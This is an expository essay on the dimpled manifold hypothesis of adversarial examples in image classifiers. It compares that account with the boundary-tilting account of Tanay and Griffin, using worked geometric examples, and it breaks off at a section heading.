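# The dimpled manifold hypothesis of adversarial examples and the debate over it

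## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and data manifolds

The dimpled manifold hypothesis is a proposed explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network gets wrong even though they differ from ordinary inputs too slightly for a person to notice. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel introduced it in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), eight years after two research groups independently discovered the effect. The hypothesis treats images as points in a space, natural images as a thin surface inside that space, and the network's boundary between two classes as a second surface. It is a claim about how training arranges the second surface around the first. Researchers still disagree about whether the claim is true and how much it added to older accounts.

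### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For a greyscale image, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. A list of n numbers is also a point in a space with n axes, so we can describe the distance between two images, or the direction in which an edit moves an image.

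Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and guacamole, the pair of classes that Shamir and colleagues use. Its last layer produces two scores, called logits, and the network outputs the class with the larger score. Let g(x) be the cat logit minus the guacamole logit at image x. The output is "cat" where g is positive and "guacamole" where it is negative, and the inputs with g(x) = 0 make up the decision boundary. Since g(x) = 0 is a single equation in n unknowns, the boundary normally has n − 1 dimensions. It would be a curve in a plane and a surface in three-dimensional space.

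The gradient of g with respect to the input lists how fast g rises as each pixel brightens. Read as a direction, it is the direction of steepest increase, and it stands at right angles to the surfaces on which g stays constant. (Training also uses gradients, but there the images stay fixed while the network's weights change. An attacker does the reverse.)

The gradient also gives a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary. If g were linear, the distance from x to the boundary would be exactly |g(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. An input can therefore be close to the boundary even when the classifier is confident. For example, if g(x) = 10 and the gradient has length 100, the estimated distance is a tenth of a unit.

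### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and every sample they tried, they found misclassified images, which they named adversarial examples, very close to correctly classified ones. This contradicted the usual assumption that a good network would at least be reliable very close to its training images. On AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel, and AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their illustration "ostrich".

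Their comparison with random noise is perhaps more informative than the ostrich examples. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. The harmful directions also carried over between networks. Examples built against one small network produced a 20% error rate on another, where somewhat larger random noise produced no errors.

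The other group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked small neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. One of their classifiers told 3s from 7s. They followed its gradient to alter an image of a 3, with a cap on the total change, until the classifier labeled it a 7, though the image only weakly resembled one. When they added a term that rewarded closeness to real 7s, the result looked like a blend of the two digits, but the attack progressed more slowly. They also noted that following the gradient can lead into regions with practically no data, where training does little to determine the classifier's output. Much of the later geometric work develops this idea.

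In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) compared the share of natural inputs that a model gets wrong with the average distance from a natural input to the nearest error. In an accurate model both are small, although one would expect such rare errors to be far from most inputs. They built an artificial case with points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Their network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Yet the nearest error to a point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

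The appearance of the perturbations is also puzzling. A perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole usually looks like faint static, and nobody could tell from looking at it which class it was meant to produce.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early and influential explanation. It attributed adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets thousands of tiny pixel changes, each pushing the output in the same direction, add up to a large shift. Four years later, Gilmer and colleagues still saw no consensus on the cause.

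### Measuring a perturbation and finding one

The Euclidean length of a perturbation d is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, ‖d‖ = √(d₁² + … + dₙ²), and the Euclidean distance between two images is the length of their difference. Lengths are not directly comparable between image sizes, because a change of 0.01 in every entry has length 0.28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 entries, and 3.9 for an image with 150,528 entries. Many researchers instead use the maximum norm, written L∞, which is the largest change to any single entry.

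The most common way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack, and it remains the standard benchmark according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). PGD climbs the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. In its Euclidean form it goes like this:

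1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
2. Rescale that gradient to a fixed step length and add it to the image.
3. If the total perturbation is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it back to length ε. Bring any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1 back inside it.
4. Repeat from the new image, until the label changes or the steps run out.

Shamir and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps, with ε = 2 for MNIST, and stopped as soon as the label changed. The L∞ version keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount at each step.

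The choice of norm partly explains why the perturbations look like noise. Shamir and colleagues point out that an L∞ perturbation changes an unimportant background pixel as much as one on the edge of the animal, which spreads even static over the whole picture. Euclidean perturbations are concentrated around the object and roughly follow its outline. The choice of norm doesn't explain why the perturbations fail to resemble the target class, which is what still needs explaining.

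PGD is not guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example, so the distance to the one it finds is only an upper bound. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at very similar loss values, which is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. Adversarial training attacks each training image and trains the network on the perturbed version with the correct label. Under strong attack, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, and 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

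### Manifolds, tangent spaces and the two parts of a perturbation

The ambient dimension n is the number of input coordinates. It is 28 × 28 = 784 for MNIST, 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 for CIFAR10, and 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at its usual resolution. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent ways an image can vary and still be the same general kind of image.

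The gap between n and k is easy to see in dSprites, an artificial dataset of simple shapes that Koulakis and Seibold (2026) use in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, so n = 4,096, but pictures of a given shape vary only in scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. All the pictures of a heart therefore lie on a four-dimensional surface that curves in a complicated way through the 4,096-dimensional space. A surface like this, which looks flat up close, is called a manifold, and the data manifold is the one that natural inputs lie on or near.

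The tangent space at a point of a manifold is the flat k-dimensional space that best approximates the manifold near that point. The remaining n − k directions are perpendicular to it. Any perturbation d splits uniquely into an on-manifold component, which lies in the tangent space, and an off-manifold component, which is perpendicular to it. If u₁, …, u_k are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space, the on-manifold component is (d·u₁)u₁ + … + (d·u_k)u_k, and the off-manifold component is d minus this sum.

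Suppose the data lie on a horizontal sheet at height 0.5 inside a three-dimensional cube, so that n = 3 and k = 2. The perturbation d = (0.03, 0.04, 0.12) is added to the point (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). Its on-manifold component, (0.03, 0.04, 0), has length 0.05, and its off-manifold component, (0, 0, 0.12), has length 0.12. The whole perturbation has length √(0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.13. The norm ratio R is the whole length divided by the on-manifold length, here 0.13 / 0.05 = 2.6. R equals 1 when a perturbation stays within the sheet, √2 (about 1.41) when it leaves at 45 degrees, and it grows without limit as the direction approaches the perpendicular. On a curved manifold the split makes sense only for short perturbations, because the surface bends away from its tangent space.

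### The manifold hypothesis

The dSprites manifold exists by construction, but for photographs we have to assume there is one. This assumption, called the manifold hypothesis, is that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. Two informal arguments give it decent support. Pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture of anything, so natural images must fill very little of the space of possible images. And slightly brightening an image or changing its contrast gives another natural image close by, which suggests that natural images form connected sheets rather than scattered points.

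Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each point and its nearest few neighbours. If data fill a k-dimensional surface evenly, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵏ, so these distances can be used to estimate k. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they ran it on images from a generator with only ten free inputs and got estimates of around ten. They acknowledged that nobody can be sure real images are samples from near a manifold.

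Those figures now look too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that neighbour-based estimators underestimate by more as the true dimension rises, and it describes the validity of the hypothesis itself as still debated. Estimates also depend heavily on the method. On the same images of the digit 1, seven of the eight estimators in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85.

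Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimated the manifold's dimension, k, using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the model's correction points almost straight back at the surface. Many such corrections around one image therefore reveal the directions perpendicular to the manifold, and subtracting the number of these directions from n gives k. On test spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions, the method returned 11 and 51. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it gives 66 for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. These values are several times higher than those of Pope and colleagues but still well under 784.

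Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) report a more serious complication in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They measured the effective dimension around individual ImageNet photographs, reduced to 4,096 greyscale pixels, at a range of scales, and found that it varied enormously. Images of a small object on a blank background had low-dimensional surroundings even at fine scales, but images full of dense texture had nearly full-dimensional ones even at fairly coarse scales. Hardly any directions around a densely textured image therefore lead off the manifold. They conclude that the results challenge "simple interpretations of the manifold hypothesis".

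Recent work on image generation gives the hypothesis some support. In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), a network that predicted clean images handled high-dimensional pixel patches, while one predicting a noisy quantity failed badly. One would expect this if clean images occupy far fewer dimensions than noise. The hypothesis seems a fair approximation for digits and simple pictures, but for textured photographs, how well it holds depends heavily on the scale at which one looks.

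### Autoencoders as a stand-in for the manifold

No formula is known for the manifold of natural images, so experimenters approximate it with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training makes the output as close as possible to the original. Every output depends on only k numbers, so the outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions inside the n-dimensional input space.

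Shamir and colleagues use this surface to approximate the data manifold. To find the tangent space near an image, they encode the image, slightly change each of the code's k entries in turn, and decode the results. They take the k resulting changes in the image as the directions that span the space. Their codes had 16 entries for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The experimenters choose k, and 3,584 is more than eighty times the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues for ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may overestimate k. Sceptics doubt that any such approximation is close enough to the real manifold.

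### The flat picture

Shamir and colleagues criticise a drawing that appears in many papers and talks, calling it "highly misleading". It shows a square containing a few clusters of red points and a few of blue, separated by a curved line that lies as far as possible from both colours. In this picture, moving a red point across the line toward the nearest blue cluster produces an adversarial example. They trace this explanation to a 2017 lecture by Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 and 2014 papers.

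Ordinary adversarial perturbations cover only a small part of the large distance between images of cats and images of guacamole, and they don't make a cat look somewhat like guacamole. If the drawing were right, they would do both, because an adversarial example would be an image part of the way to the other class.

The problem with the drawing is that the data fill both of its dimensions, so n equals k and every direction is on-manifold. With a third dimension, the square becomes a sheet inside a cube, and a point can move off it. If the curved line extended up and down into a vertical wall, the old explanation would still hold, because the shortest path through the wall would run along the sheet. Shamir and colleagues argue that training instead produces a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples around the training images, so the shortest path across it is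 straight up or down.

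## The dimpled manifold account as its authors argue it

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer best known as a co-inventor of RSA encryption, presents the idea in *Lecture* (2023), a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. He begins with images that vary along one dimension, greyer to the left and greener to the right, so cats lie toward the left and guacamole toward the right. A network would put its boundary roughly in the middle. Shamir then adds a second dimension that has no bearing on the answer, such as whether the top left corner of the picture is brighter than average. He grants that most people would expect the dividing point to become a vertical line, since a sensible classifier would ignore the new dimension.

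He doesn't dispute this for so simple a case. But when several clusters of cat and guacamole images alternate along the data, he says, the boundary runs along the data instead of across it. The classifier labels everything above the boundary as a cat and everything below it as guacamole, and the boundary bends slightly to pass on the correct side of each cluster.

### A sheet of images inside a cube

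Shamir and colleagues repeat the example with one more dimension, arranging red and blue clusters on the horizontal sheet like the squares of a chessboard. A network trained on these points produced a nearly horizontal boundary very close to the whole sheet. Its dimples are shallow dips under the red clusters and shallow bumps over the blue ones. If red stands for cats and blue for guacamole, moving a cat down through the boundary changes its label, as does moving guacamole up through it.

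Such a boundary can classify well because only the part near the data affects the network's score on real images. In the autoencoder approximation of the CIFAR10 manifold, 2,944 of the 3,072 directions at each image are perpendicular to the manifold. In another of Shamir's examples, where the data lie along a line in three-dimensional space, the trained boundary undulates gently near the line and has a wild shape far from it.

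The account also addresses how equally small changes can make a network classify a cat as guacamole, a car, a frog or an aeroplane. On a flat map of the data, every class would have to lie next to every other class everywhere. Shamir argues that this would require a fractal-like arrangement, which a fairly simple device like a neural network could not produce. With extra dimensions, each class can have one large region, and all the regions can meet near the data. For three classes, he compares this to an apple cut into three wedges, with the natural images lying along the core. Every point on the core is close to all three wedges, so the cuts only have to shift slightly to put each stretch of the core in the correct wedge. A thousand classes would need much more room around the core than an apple has, but image spaces have thousands of perpendicular directions.

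### How training would bend the boundary

Training starts from random weights, so the initial boundary doesn't depend on the data. Suppose that in some region it passes well above the sheet, so every image there lies below it and the network labels them all guacamole. The real guacamole images are already classified correctly, so they have little effect. The cat images are misclassified, and each update moves the boundary down toward them. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the guacamole images are misclassified, and the updates move it up. This movement toward the sheet is the clinging phase. It should be quick, because all the misclassified images in a region push the boundary in the same direction.

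Once the boundary has reached the image manifold, neighbouring images start to push it in opposite directions. It has to pass under an image of a cat and over a nearby image of guacamole, and most of the training time goes into these adjustments, which make up the dimpling phase. Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin sheet of pliable metal that receives many light hammer blows in each pass through the training data. Over time, the metal takes on the shape of the image manifold, apart from a dent at each cluster. A gentle dent covers several training images and the gaps between them, where no blow lands. New images that fall in those gaps also get the correct label, so the account includes a rough explanation of why networks generalise.

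Shamir and colleagues have to assume that most updates push the boundary off the manifold. An update moves the boundary perpendicular to itself, which isn't necessarily perpendicular to the manifold. If the initial boundary crossed the manifold at roughly a right angle, updates would mostly slide it along the data. The assumption is reasonable in high dimensions, where a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional manifold, but it is much less obvious in the three-dimensional drawing that makes the argument look natural.

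Shamir also told his Heidelberg audience that no force pushes the boundary away from the image manifold. This would be strictly true only if correctly classified images had no influence on training. Under the logistic loss, a standard choice for two classes, the loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The image's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^q). This is 0.993 for a badly misclassified image with q = −5 and 0.007 for a safely classified one with q = 5, about 150 times less. The inward pushes therefore dominate early in training. Later, when nearly every image is on the correct side of the boundary, the remaining pushes are weak and mostly outward. This agrees with Shamir's description of the later phase, in which the average distance between images and boundary slowly grows as the dimples deepen.

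### Why the dimples can stay shallow

Training rewards confidence as well as correct labels. With a large enough gradient, an image can have a high score and still lie very close to the boundary. A network whose output changes very steeply in the perpendicular direction can therefore be confident about both a cat image and a nearby guacamole image while its boundary hardly bends. Shamir and colleagues argue that this makes training easier, since the boundary never has to turn sharply between neighbouring images of opposite classes.

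A small invented example, offered purely as an illustration, makes the geometry exact. Let x be the position along the data and z the height above it, and let all the data lie on the line z = 0. The classifier computes

f(x, z) = sin(πx/2) + a·z

and answers "cat" where f is positive and "guacamole" where it is negative. The number a sets the steepness in the perpendicular direction. There are two training images, a cat at x = 1, where f = 1, and guacamole at x = 3, where f = −1.

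Setting f to zero gives the boundary, z = −sin(πx/2)/a. With a = 20, it passes 0.05 below the cat and 0.05 above the guacamole. It crosses the data line, z = 0, at x = 2, a distance of 1 from each image. The boundary is therefore twenty times closer vertically than along the data. The gradient of f is ((π/2)·cos(πx/2), a). The cosine is zero at x = 1 and x = 3, so the gradient at both training images is (0, 20), exactly perpendicular to the data. Between the images the gradient tilts slightly. At x = 1.5 it is about 3 degrees off the perpendicular, and a short step along it has a norm ratio R of 18.

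Moving the cat straight down by 0.1 gives f(1, −0.1) = 1 − 2 = −1, the same score as the real guacamole two units away. So this tiny step changes the label and also produces full confidence in the wrong answer, as real attacks often do.

Varying a changes the picture from the flat one to the dimpled one:

| Steepness a | Distance from the cat straight down to the boundary | Distance to the nearest boundary point in any direction | Steepest tilt of the boundary |
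|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no crossing | 1, along the data | 90° (vertical walls) |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00, almost along the data | 86° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83, diagonally | 58° |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2, straight down | 17° |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05, straight down | 4.5° |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01, straight down | 0.9° |

The straight drop is the shortest path to the boundary only when a is at least π/2, or about 1.57. For smaller positive values of a, the nearest boundary point lies off to one side, even though the gradient at the cat still points straight up. A perpendicular gradient at the training images is therefore not enough to establish the dimpled picture. The gradient must also be large compared with how quickly the classifier changes along the data.

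No single coordinate needs a steep slope. If we replace z with 400 perpendicular coordinates, each with a slope of 1, the gradient at the cat has length √400 = 20, and the boundary is again 0.05 away. The shortest perturbation changes each coordinate by only 0.0025. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of tiny effects in 2014, but here it occurs only in directions perpendicular to the data.

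The example's geometry is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a would be large. On the data themselves, where z = 0, f equals sin(πx/2) for every value of a. The classifier therefore gives the same answers with the same confidence at a = 0 and at a = 20, and the training loss gives no reason to prefer the steep version. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that large perpendicular gradients do occur when the data lie in a flat subspace. In their setting, though, the gradients are large because training leaves the random starting weights in those directions unchanged, not because steepness helps the network learn. The argument from ease of training is more plausible on a curved manifold, where the directions perpendicular to the sheet at one image run partly along it at another, so training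 does adjust the weights that govern them.

### The puzzles the picture is meant to solve

Shamir and colleagues argue that a boundary this close to the data would explain several odd properties of adversarial examples, starting with what the examples are. All real images of cats and guacamole lie on the thin image manifold, but above and below it are vast regions of pseudo-images that the network labels as one or the other, although they look like neither. An attack moves a cat image a tiny distance ε down to the boundary and another ε beyond it, into a region of what Shamir calls pseudo-guacamoles. The distance is short because the gradient perpendicular to the manifold is large.

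In Heidelberg, Shamir went further with a quantitative version of the model, which predicts an adversarial distance of about 1 regardless of the dataset, the type of network or the number of pixels. He gave average distances of 1.72 for MNIST, 0.73 for CIFAR10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The average distance between two images rises from about 9 to 19 to 132 across these datasets, yet the adversarial distance, strikingly, doesn't grow with it. The claim of a universal constant is harder to accept, because the attacks in the 2022 version of the paper by Shamir and colleagues imply average distances of roughly 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 for the same datasets, a nearly sevenfold range. The choice of network and attack evidently matters a good deal, so Shamir would need to specify which ones his prediction of "about 1" applies to.

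They use a short calculation to explain why the perturbations look like noise. They choose axes so that the direction from a cat to the nearest guacamole image is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). A random direction of length 1 perpendicular to it has the form (0, x₂, x₃, …, xₙ), with each entry around 1/√n in size, or about 0.0026 at the usual ImageNet resolution. Such a vector doesn't look green or mushy, because it has no component in the guacamole direction. This explains well why the perturbation needn't resemble its target, but less well what it does look like, because an attack follows a particular perpendicular direction determined by the network's weights, not a random one. The Euclidean perturbations that roughly trace the animal's outline are evidence of this.

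The same reasoning offers an explanation for why more robust networks tend to be less accurate. A large perpendicular gradient makes it easy to fit the boundary around the images in training, but equally easy to move an image across it in an attack. Limiting the gradient to make attacks harder forces the boundary to bend more sharply between neighbouring images, and it may then miss some small clusters altogether. In the sine example, lowering a from 20 to 1 raises the boundary's steepest tilt from 4.5 to 58 degrees. On this view, the trade-off comes from the difficulty of training, and a classifier could still be both accurate and robust. At a = 0, for example, the boundary consists of vertical walls that separate the two training images correctly and stay a full unit away from each.

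People still see a cat in the attacked image. On this account, that is because the attack leaves the on-manifold content almost unchanged, so the cat stays grey and textured, while the network reacts to additional dimensions that Shamir calls "meaningless and useless" to a human being. This seems to describe the difference between people and networks correctly, but it does little to explain it. Human vision also develops mostly on natural scenes, which constrain its behavior off the manifold no better than training images constrain a network's. The account would need a reason why brains don't exploit the extra dimensions the way networks supposedly do.

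Shamir and colleagues also apply the picture to adversarial training, which they say mainly deepens the dimples, and to the surprising success of networks trained on perturbed images with the wrong labels. They are more cautious about transfer, in which a perturbation built against one network often fools another. Different networks should have similarly shaped boundaries near the data, since the boundaries all follow the same manifold. But two boundaries can follow the same manifold and still have their cat sides facing opposite ways, and Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main remaining mystery.

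### From three claims to two

The hypothesis changed between its first version in June 2021 and a heavily revised one in June 2022. The 2021 version consisted of three claims: that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, that the decision boundary of a trained network lies very close to that manifold, and that the network has large gradients there that point roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

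The 2022 version makes two claims, which Shamir and colleagues describe as testable. The first is that training has two distinct phases, a typically fast clinging phase followed by a typically slower dimpling phase. The second is that networks develop large gradients near the training examples, roughly perpendicular to the manifold, because these gradients help training. The low dimension of natural images was previously one of the model's claims, but this version presents it as a well-known fact on which the model rests.

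The more important change concerns the boundary. The 2021 claim describes a finished network, so anyone can in principle check it by measuring how far the boundary is from real images. The 2022 claim describes how the boundary moves during training, so a test has to follow the boundary from its random starting position. A boundary that started near the data and stayed there would satisfy the 2021 claim but contradict the 2022 one. The revised claim therefore rules out more possibilities, which is to its credit, although neither version defines how close is "very close" or how large a gradient has to be.

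The 2022 text is marked "Preprint. Under review." Melamed's *Publications* page, which has entries up to 2026, still lists the paper as a preprint, while several of her later papers appear with conference venues. Shamir has presented the work widely. He spoke at the Technion in Haifa on 1 June 2021, shortly before the paper came out. The announcement, the Technion's *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), described the theory as explaining all the strange properties of adversarial examples "in a simple and intuitive way". He gave a talk with the same title and nearly the same abstract at CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, where his host was Aleksander Mądry, a leading proponent of the rival account based on non-robust features. He used the title again at the University of Vienna in May 2022 and at RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre, in January 2024. By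 then the abstract also mentioned films of decision boundaries evolving during training.

The talks are bolder in tone than the paper. The paper calls the dimpled manifold model a "conceptual framework" and says networks are "likely" to produce such boundaries. In Heidelberg, Shamir described adversarial examples as a mystery for which he had seen no really good explanation, told the audience that they would fully understand them by the end of the talk, and declared "another mystery solved" after one of his explanations. Melamed has been more restrained in her later work. A 2023 paper by Melamed and colleagues credits the 2021 paper with showing "empirically" that the boundary clings to the data. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which she and Shamir wrote with Gilad Yehudai, calls the idea that adversarial perturbations are perpendicular to a low-dimensional data manifold a "hypothesis",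 and lists the dimpled manifold paper among several works that suggested it, some from as early as 2016 and 2017.

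## Boundary tilting and the question of what was new

Five years before the dimpled manifold paper, Tanay and Griffin (2016) of University College London traced adversarial examples to a decision boundary that lies too close to the data. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* starts from an apparent paradox. Deep networks separate the classes well, yet every image seems to have an image of some other class right beside it. Tanay and Griffin's solution is that training and test images occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible images. A boundary can separate two classes cleanly on that surface and still lean so far toward it that it passes close to all the images. Networks tolerate random noise because it rarely points straight at the boundary.

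### The objection to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin disputed the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, which most researchers then accepted. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that if a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn. This change grows with n, so classifiers with many inputs should be easy to attack. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score also grows with n, so the change relative to the score stays the same.

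To check this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies n by about 51. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Enlarging the images multiplies their own lengths by 200/28, and 4.6 × 200/28 is about 33, so the larger images were hardly any easier to attack. The perturbations also looked equally conspicuous at both sizes.

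They then built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images per class, the SVM ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Moving a black-half image along the SVM's gradient turns its right half grey at the boundary and white beyond it, which makes it a genuine member of the other class. Linearity in high dimension is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples. It may still contribute, since small changes add up across many pixels once the weights point in an unhelpful direction.

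### The deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin identify unhelpful directions by comparing every linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. An attack on it moves an image straight toward the other class, so the perturbation looks like a difference between the classes. They treat the nearest-centroid classifier as the linear classifier with the weakest adversarial examples.

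For any other linear classifier, they take the average image i of one class and reflect it through the boundary. The reflection m has a score of the same size as i but the opposite sign, and no closer image has that score. If m lands on the other class's average j, the classifier has changed its answer for a good reason. If m lands right next to i, a tiny change has produced a confident error. They define the adversarial strength as

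s = arctan(‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖),

which runs from 0 to 90 degrees. When the boundary passes near the midpoint between the averages, s is simply the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. They call this the deviation angle, θ.

In a later paper, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) relate the angle θ to the average distance from the training images to the boundary. For two classes of equal size, they show that this distance is ½‖j − i‖ cos θ, counting distances for misclassified images as negative. At 60 degrees, it is half that of the nearest-centroid classifier, and at 87 degrees it is about a twentieth.

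A classifier can have a large deviation angle without losing accuracy. If the data do not vary in some direction, tilting the boundary toward that direction leaves every label unchanged, provided the tilt stays below 90 degrees. If the data vary a little, a few labels change. For normally distributed data with variance 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. So wherever the data have directions of low variance, any linear classifier can be tilted to give another with almost the same accuracy and arbitrarily strong adversarial examples.

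### Tilting as overfitting

This shows that bad boundaries exist, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute this to overfitting. They returned to the black-and-white problem and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could do better than 2.5% error. With suitable regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, the SVM's deviation angle was about 3 degrees. Without it, the SVM separated even the noise images perfectly, and the angle rose to 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled this second SVM were faint, fine-grained and meaningless, much like those that fool deep networks.

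The same thing happened with real digits when they trained SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The level is set by a parameter C, which is larger when regularisation is weaker. As C rose from 0.00001 to 10, the deviation angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. From C = 0.1 upward, training error approached zero while test error increased, the usual sign of overfitting.

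To see where the boundary leaned, they also sorted the 783 directions perpendicular to the line between the two averages by how much the training images varied in each. With moderate regularisation, the boundary leaned mainly into high-variance directions, and with weak regularisation it leaned increasingly into low-variance ones. It never leaned into the about 145 directions in which the training images don't vary, because those directions can't help tell the images apart. Overfitting can therefore explain steep slopes in directions where the data vary slightly, but not in directions where they don't vary at all.

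I think the weakest part of this account is the diagnosis of overfitting itself, and the evidence against it comes from the same paper.

When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the best-regularised SVM had a test error of 1.2%, but its deviation angle was about 86 degrees. An attacker could change the SVM's answer by altering pixels that weren't part of the digit. A more thorough rescaling, which equalises the variance in every direction, gave 1.5% test error and perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸. Both classifiers were extremely fragile despite their low test error, so a boundary can tilt severely without any loss of test accuracy.

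### Short perpendicular perturbations from a straight boundary

A linear counterpart of the earlier sine example makes the overlap with the dimpled manifold hypothesis exact. Again the data lie on the line z = 0, with a cat at x = 1 and guacamole now at x = −1. The classifier computes

f(x, z) = x + a·z

and answers "cat" where f is positive. With a = 20, the cat's score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 20), which has length √401, or about 20.02. The distance to the boundary is 1/20.02, or 0.05. The gradient stands at 87 degrees to the data line, and the norm ratio R is 20. Going twice as far gives a score of −1, the same as real guacamole. Tanay and Griffin's formula agrees, since the two averages are 2 apart, the deviation angle is 87.1 degrees, and ½ × 2 × cos 87.1° is 0.05.

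| Steepness a | Straight boundary: distance from the cat | Straight boundary: angle between gradient and data line | Sine boundary: distance from the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 79° | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 87° | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.01 |

For steep classifiers the distances are practically the same. At the training images, the sine classifier's gradient is exactly perpendicular and the straight classifier's is 3 degrees off. Halfway between a training image and the crossing point, the sine classifier's gradient is also about 3 degrees off. No experiment with an approximate image manifold could detect so small a difference, so short, nearly perpendicular perturbations are not evidence of dimples.

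Dimples become necessary when the classes alternate. With cats at x = 1 and x = 5 and guacamole at x = 3, a straight boundary fails because it can cross the data line only once. The sine boundary crosses at x = 2 and x = 4 and classifies all three points correctly. Near each crossing it is almost a straight line, tilted 4.5 degrees from the data line when a = 20. A dimpled boundary is in effect a chain of pieces tilted in alternating directions. Shamir and colleagues say much the same in an appendix, noting that zooming in between two data points in their experiment reveals the tilting that Tanay and Griffin described.

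The dimpled account also adds an explanation of how training produces adversarial examples, and here the two accounts conflict. Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary tilts because the classifier fits noise, so more data or better regularisation should weaken adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues argue that steep perpendicular gradients help the network fit the real classes, so adversarial examples should persist in networks that generalise well, and removing them should reduce accuracy.

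### Codimension

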